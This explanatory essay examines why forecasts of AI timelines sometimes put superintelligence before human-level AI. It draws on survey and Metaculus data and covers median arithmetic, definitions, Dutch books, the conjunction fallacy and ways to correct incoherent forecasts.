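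Grace's 2022 survey had a similarly odd result within a single group of researchers. One random subset gave a median probability of 5% that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another gave a median of 10% for the same outcome caused specifically by a failure to control AI, even though the specific case can't be more likely than the general one. AI Impacts pointed out that different people answered the two questions, so their answers didn't logically have to agree.

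The June 2030 date calculated for superintelligence is also uncertain because the date of weak AGI is uncertain. Metaculus displayed a range from April 2026 to May 2031 beside its median for weak AGI, so some forecasters expected even weak AGI to arrive after June 2030.

In a related question, 240 forecasters estimated how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent "oracle", a system that answers questions, would appear. Their median was 22.4 months, with a displayed range from five months to just over 13 years. Adding that median to the date for weak AGI gives August 2029, ten months before the calculated date for superintelligence in general. This order is reasonable because an oracle only has to answer questions, while the broader milestone includes playing sports and preparing food.

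All these intervals are much shorter than researchers' answers implied in 2023. The researchers' medians were 10% within two years of HLMI and 60% within 30. If the probability rose steadily between those points, it would reach 50% after about 24 years, compared with less than three on Metaculus. Yet Metaculus measured from weak AGI, a much easier milestone than HLMI, so its interval should have been longer. Forecasters on Metaculus in 2025 evidently expected much faster progress than the researchers had two years earlier, though some of the gap may come from Metaculus asking for a number of months instead of probabilities for fixed periods.

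## How to tell a mistaken inverted answer from a coherent one

Inverted dates, which put superintelligence before human-level AI, have four main sources: arithmetic on medians, different respondents for each question, definitions under which superintelligence doesn't imply human-level AI, and errors of reasoning. The first two can invert the dates even when every forecaster is consistent, so it makes sense to rule them out before examining the forecasters' reasoning.

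### Medians that do not add up

Suppose a forecaster considers three futures equally likely. The table shows how many years from now each milestone arrives, and the interval between weak AGI and superintelligence.

| | Weak AGI | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future A | 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Future B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Future C | 10 | 11 | 11 | 1 |
| Median | 0 | 5 | 10 | 1 |

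Superintelligence never comes before human-level AI in these futures. But adding the median interval to the median date for weak AGI puts superintelligence at year 1 (0 + 1), four years before the median for human-level AI. The forecaster's actual median for superintelligence is year 10.

The sum is wrong because the two medians come from different sets of futures. Weak AGI arrives in year 0 in A and B, while the interval is one year in B and C. In A, an early arrival is followed by a long interval, and adding the medians does not account for that connection.

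Means do add up. The mean date for weak AGI (3⅓) plus the mean interval (4) equals the mean date for superintelligence (7⅓). But a few extreme answers can make a mean useless. Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, shows that in the same data the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation of labor was about 784,000 years, although the median was 70.

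Asking for the date of superintelligence directly tests for this source of inversion. If that date is later than the one for human-level AI, the addition caused the inversion. A forecaster who works with scenarios can also add the numbers within each scenario and then take the median, which gives the correct answer of year 10 here.

The Metaculus figures that seem to put superintelligence three years before general AI rely on this kind of addition. In *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, a discussion thread about an earlier set of those figures, one commenter pointed out that the figures could fail to match even if the same people answered all three questions and each person's answers were consistent.

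### Different people, or the same people at different times

Forecasters can also contradict one another without contradicting themselves. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, give an example with three judges who each answer only some of the questions. With their abstract events relabelled as AI milestones, where superintelligence entails human-level AI, part of the example looks like this:

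| | Alice | Bob | Chris | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | 20% | No answer | 0% | 10% |
| Superintelligence | No answer | 40% | 0% | 20% |

Nobody has made a mistake. Bob must think human-level AI is at least 40% likely, but he didn't give an estimate for it, so his optimism raises only the average for superintelligence.

One way to test for this is to compare the two answers of each person who answered both questions. If nobody answered both, it helps to know why people answered one question and not the other. Random assignment makes the groups similar, so a large gap between large groups is unlikely to be due to chance differences in who was asked each question. On Metaculus, people choose which questions to answer, so the groups may differ a lot.

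If a forecaster updates one answer and forgets the other, the two answers reflect views held at different times. Another commenter in the Metaculus thread says it is hard to keep every forecast up to date. Comparing only answers given on the same day removes this problem.

When the same people answer both questions, inverted group medians prove that at least one person's dates are inverted. If nobody's were, everyone who expects superintelligence by any given year would also expect human-level AI by that year. At least half the group would then expect human-level AI by the median year for superintelligence, so the median for human-level AI could not be later.

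Equal medians, like those in the AIMS survey, can hide inverted answers. If three people expect human-level AI in 3, 5 and 10 years, and superintelligence in 10, 5 and 3 years respectively, both medians are 5 years even though the third person expects superintelligence first. Survey reports could show how common such answers are by including the share of respondents who gave them.

### Checking the definitions

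If one person has directly given an inverted pair of dates, the next step is to look for a possible machine that meets the definition of superintelligence but not the definition of human-level AI. For Bostrom's superintelligence and Grace and colleagues' HLMI, one example is a superintelligence that can't wire a house.

An inverted answer is harder to judge under the Metaculus definitions. According to the thread, the first general AI must pass a two-hour Turing test with adversarial judges and assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari. It must also average 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems. A machine that equals the best human specialists at everything should pass all these tests. But the general AI question is about when such a system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", whereas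 the interval question is about when a superintelligence will be created. A superintelligence that its developer kept secret would therefore count for the interval question but not for the general AI question.

That makes an inversion possible, but not always reasonable. On these definitions, a forecaster who puts superintelligence three years before general AI needs to expect a delay of about three years before anyone runs the tests, for example because the developer keeps the machine secret. If the forecaster expects the developer to announce the machine within weeks, the definitions don't explain the three-year gap.

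### A bet that always loses

Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 40% chance by 2045 and human-level AI a 30% chance by the same year. If superintelligence entails human-level AI, someone betting against the forecaster at these odds can make a guaranteed profit.

At 40%, the forecaster should regard $40 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if superintelligence exists by 2045. At 30%, $30 is a fair price for a similar ticket on human-level AI. An opponent sells the forecaster the superintelligence ticket for $40 and buys the human-level ticket from the forecaster for $30. The forecaster is now $10 down, and the rest depends on what exists in 2045:

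| In 2045 | Forecaster receives | Forecaster pays | Total, with the initial $10 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $0 | −$10 |
| Human-level AI only | $0 | $100 | −$110 |
| Both | $100 | $100 | −$10 |
| Superintelligence only | $100 | $0 | +$90 |

Because superintelligence implies human-level AI, the last row can't happen. The forecaster therefore loses at least $10 whatever happens, which bettors call a Dutch book. This reasoning goes back to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, whose coherence theorem, as *Bounded arbitrage and nearly rational behavior* (2022) notes, involves a no-arbitrage condition. Under this condition, nobody can make a riskless profit from the forecaster's prices.

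If entailment fails, the last row is possible and the loss is no longer sure. The forecaster might, for example, hold these beliefs about 2045:

- neither milestone, 55%
- human-level AI only, 5%
- both, 25%
- superintelligence only, 15%

These add up to 40% for superintelligence and 30% for human-level AI. By the forecaster's own estimates, the two bets together have an expected value of zero, because the 15% chance of winning $90 balances the losses. The prices are therefore fair, and the opponent could lose money.

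The betting prices show that, if superintelligence entails human-level AI, no possible future fits the forecaster's numbers. This holds even if nobody would place the bets. One could reasonably doubt that anyone would, since money might be worth little in a world with a superintelligence.

The table also suggests a question that separates an error of reasoning from a coherent forecast: how likely is it that by 2045 superintelligence will exist and human-level AI will not? The rules of probability require that

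P(S and not H) = P(S) − P(H) + P(H and not S).

The last term can't be negative, so someone who answered 40% and 30% must now say at least 10%. A respondent who says 0% has made an error. One who says 15% and describes a machine that can't wire houses has given a coherent answer if the definitions allow such a machine. If they don't, the probabilities are still consistent, but the respondent has misread a definition.

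### The conjunction fallacy and a misreading that resembles it

If superintelligence implies human-level AI, then "superintelligence by 2045" covers the same futures as "human-level AI and superintelligence by 2045". Anyone who rates superintelligence by 2045 as more likely than human-level AI by 2045 has therefore given the combination of two things a higher probability than one of them. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known example, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student with a strong interest in social justice. Most judged her more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than a bank teller.

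"Feminist bank teller" fits the story about Linda better than "bank teller" does, so it feels more probable, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Predd and colleagues call the fallacy a robust finding and note that experts commit it too. AI forecasters may make the same mistake, because an AI that redesigns itself until it surpasses everyone makes a story and is easier to picture than a machine that can do every ordinary job.

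Critics of the Linda experiment have objected that people may take "bank teller", when it appears next to "feminist bank teller", to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Forecasters could likewise take "human-level AI" to mean AI at human level and no higher. Someone who gives 30% to that and 40% to superintelligence is coherent, because their forecast implies a 70% chance of at least human-level AI, which is higher than their 40% for superintelligence. Writing "at least human-level" in the question prevents this misreading.

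### The forecasts for all tasks and all occupations

The gap between the 2023 survey's forecasts for every task (2047) and every occupation (2116) is similarly puzzling. The 2016 survey had the same result, and Grace (2017) wrote in *Some survey results!* that full automation of labor is "logically required to be before HLMI".

The four sources of inverted dates apply here too. Nobody obtained these dates by adding medians, and the respondents' own median answers, which Grace gives for 2016 and Adamczewski for 2023, also differ greatly:

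| Survey | What respondents estimated | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Years until a 50% chance | 40 | 90 |
| 2016 | Chance within 20 years | 10% | 0.01% |
| 2023 | Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| 2023 | Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

The survey randomly assigned the two questions to different people, so the two groups should have held similar views. In 2023, it received 1,714 answers about tasks and 774 about occupations. Chance is a poor explanation for a 50-year gap that appeared in both surveys.

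The remaining explanations concern how respondents read the questions or reasoned about them. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, an essay by a former employee of AI Impacts, the group that runs the survey, considers several. Its best guess is that respondents differed over what a "task" is. They may have pictured something narrow and well specified, whereas an occupation also includes vague responsibilities. The examples respondents saw first could have encouraged this, because respondents gave two of the four occupations, surgeon and AI researcher, later dates than any of the tasks.

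Alternatively, respondents may have thought about feasibility for tasks but adoption for occupations, despite instructions to consider only feasibility. They would then have been making the strange but not illogical forecast that employers would still be hiring people more than half a century after machines could do every job better and more cheaply.

Nobody answered both questions, so the survey can't show whether any individual was inconsistent. The essay suggests asking some people both questions. It also proposes checking the existing data to see whether people who happened to see harder example tasks gave later dates for "every task". If they did, the examples influenced what they took the phrase to mean.

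Adamczewski deals with the gap by combining the answers to both questions, which gives a median of 2073. He has a good reason to do this, because most people who report the survey mention only the earlier forecast. But if respondents meant different things by "task" and "occupation", 2073 isn't a forecast for either milestone, and a reader who sees only that figure can't tell how much the wording mattered.

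AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a more recent round of the survey, from 2024, and its subtitle describes advanced AI as "sooner than we thought". Newer forecasts would not by themselves explain why the wording had made such a difference.

### Rewording the question and asking again

A survey designer who wants to prevent inverted answers can write both definitions over the same list of tasks, with "at least" in the human-level one. Any remaining inversion is then a mistake. But people who expected a superintelligence to struggle with house wiring can no longer express that view, because the new questions don't cover it. Rewording also prevents comparison with earlier rounds, which is why Katja Grace's team has kept its questions almost identical from year to year.

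Researchers can show respondents their two answers side by side without changing the question. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, observe that people can hold incoherent beliefs without realising it and may want to revise them once someone points this out. But a respondent who meant the inversion may take the display as a hint that the answer is wrong. Showing all respondents their answers, inverted or not, and asking neutrally whether they want to change anything puts less pressure on such people. Researchers should also keep the original answers.

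Asking respondents why they put superintelligence first loses the least information, because it changes no answers. But it takes time, and some people will invent a reason for a typing error. It is quicker to interview test respondents before the survey begins. In an FAQ about the survey, Katja Grace says her team had test respondents talk aloud about what the questions meant and how they arrived at their answers. From a dozen such conversations, a researcher could learn that people read "human-level" as an exact level, but not how common the misreading was.

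### Forcing an order or dropping answers

An online form can reject any date for superintelligence that is earlier than the date for human-level AI. This catches typing errors, but someone who meant to enter 2045 for superintelligence and 2050 for human-level AI has to give a false date for one of them. The researcher then sees the same year for both and can't tell that the respondent disagreed with the required order. Müller and Bostrom imposed an order less visibly, by asking in their interval question what would happen "thereafter".

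There is a partial precedent for dropping inverted answers: Grace and colleagues removed descending probabilities for a single milestone as "logically impossible". Such probabilities are impossible however the milestone is defined, but an inversion between two milestones is impossible only if one entails the other. Dropping every inverted answer would therefore remove some sensible ones.

It could also bias the results, as in this invented example:

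| Respondent | Human-level AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| A | Year 8 | Year 15 |
| B | Year 10 | Year 18 |
| C | Year 12 | Year 20 |
| D | Year 30 | Year 14 |
| E | Year 40 | Year 16 |

The median answers are year 12 for human-level AI and year 16 for superintelligence. D and E expect a few physical tasks to delay human-level AI for decades. Excluding their answers changes the medians to years 10 and 18, which doubles the gap from four years to eight. Excluding inverted answers is most likely to remove people who took "every task" literally, so the remaining answers put human-level AI earlier than the full group did.

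### Moving the numbers to the nearest coherent pair

Statisticians can also replace incoherent probabilities with the closest coherent ones. Predd and colleagues build on a method by Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi that finds the coherent forecasts with the smallest total squared difference from the originals. For forecasts of 40% and 30%, the method gives 35% for both milestones.

Hess and Levine describe a theorem that gives a reason to make the change. It concerns proper scoring rules, under which forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they really believe. For any such rule, there is a matching measure of distance, and the nearest coherent forecast by that measure scores better than the incoherent one, whatever happens. The table shows this for the squared-error rule, where lower penalties are better:

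| In 2045 | Penalty for 40% and 30% | Penalty for 35% and 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.250 | 0.245 |
| Human-level AI only | 0.650 | 0.545 |
| Both | 0.850 | 0.845 |
| Superintelligence only | 0.450 | 0.545 |

As with the bets, the last row matters only if entailment fails. If it does fail, the original forecast is better in the future that the forecaster was trying to warn about.

The choice of distance sometimes matters too. One measure that Hess and Levine discuss, based on the logarithmic scoring rule, gives about 34.8% for each milestone instead of 35%. But if a forecaster assigns 10% to superintelligence and 0.1% to human-level AI, squared differences give 5.05% for both, while the logarithmic measure gives about 1%.

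If superintelligence entails human-level AI, adjusting both probabilities to 35% removes the inversion but also leaves no chance of human-level AI without superintelligence in 2045. The coherent forecaster from the betting example gave 15% to superintelligence alone and 5% to human-level AI alone, and the adjustment reduces both to zero. It also corrects some mistakes badly. Someone who typed the two numbers in the wrong boxes meant 40% for human-level AI and 30% for superintelligence, so swapping them would recover the forecast. Someone who read "human-level" as "no higher than human level" meant 70% for human-level AI and 40% for superintelligence.

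A group's combined forecast can depend on when the adjustment happens. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) distinguishes fixing each person's forecast before combining them, combining first and fixing the result, and doing both in one step. Suppose a second forecaster gives superintelligence 20% and human-level AI 50%. Averaging this with the original 40% and 30% gives 30% for superintelligence and 40% for human-level AI. That pair is coherent, so it needs no fixing and the inversion can go unnoticed. Fixing the inverted forecast first gives averages of 27.5% and 42.5%. Either way, a reader who sees only the final pair can't tell that one forecaster gave superintelligence the higher probability, or whether that forecaster had a reason.
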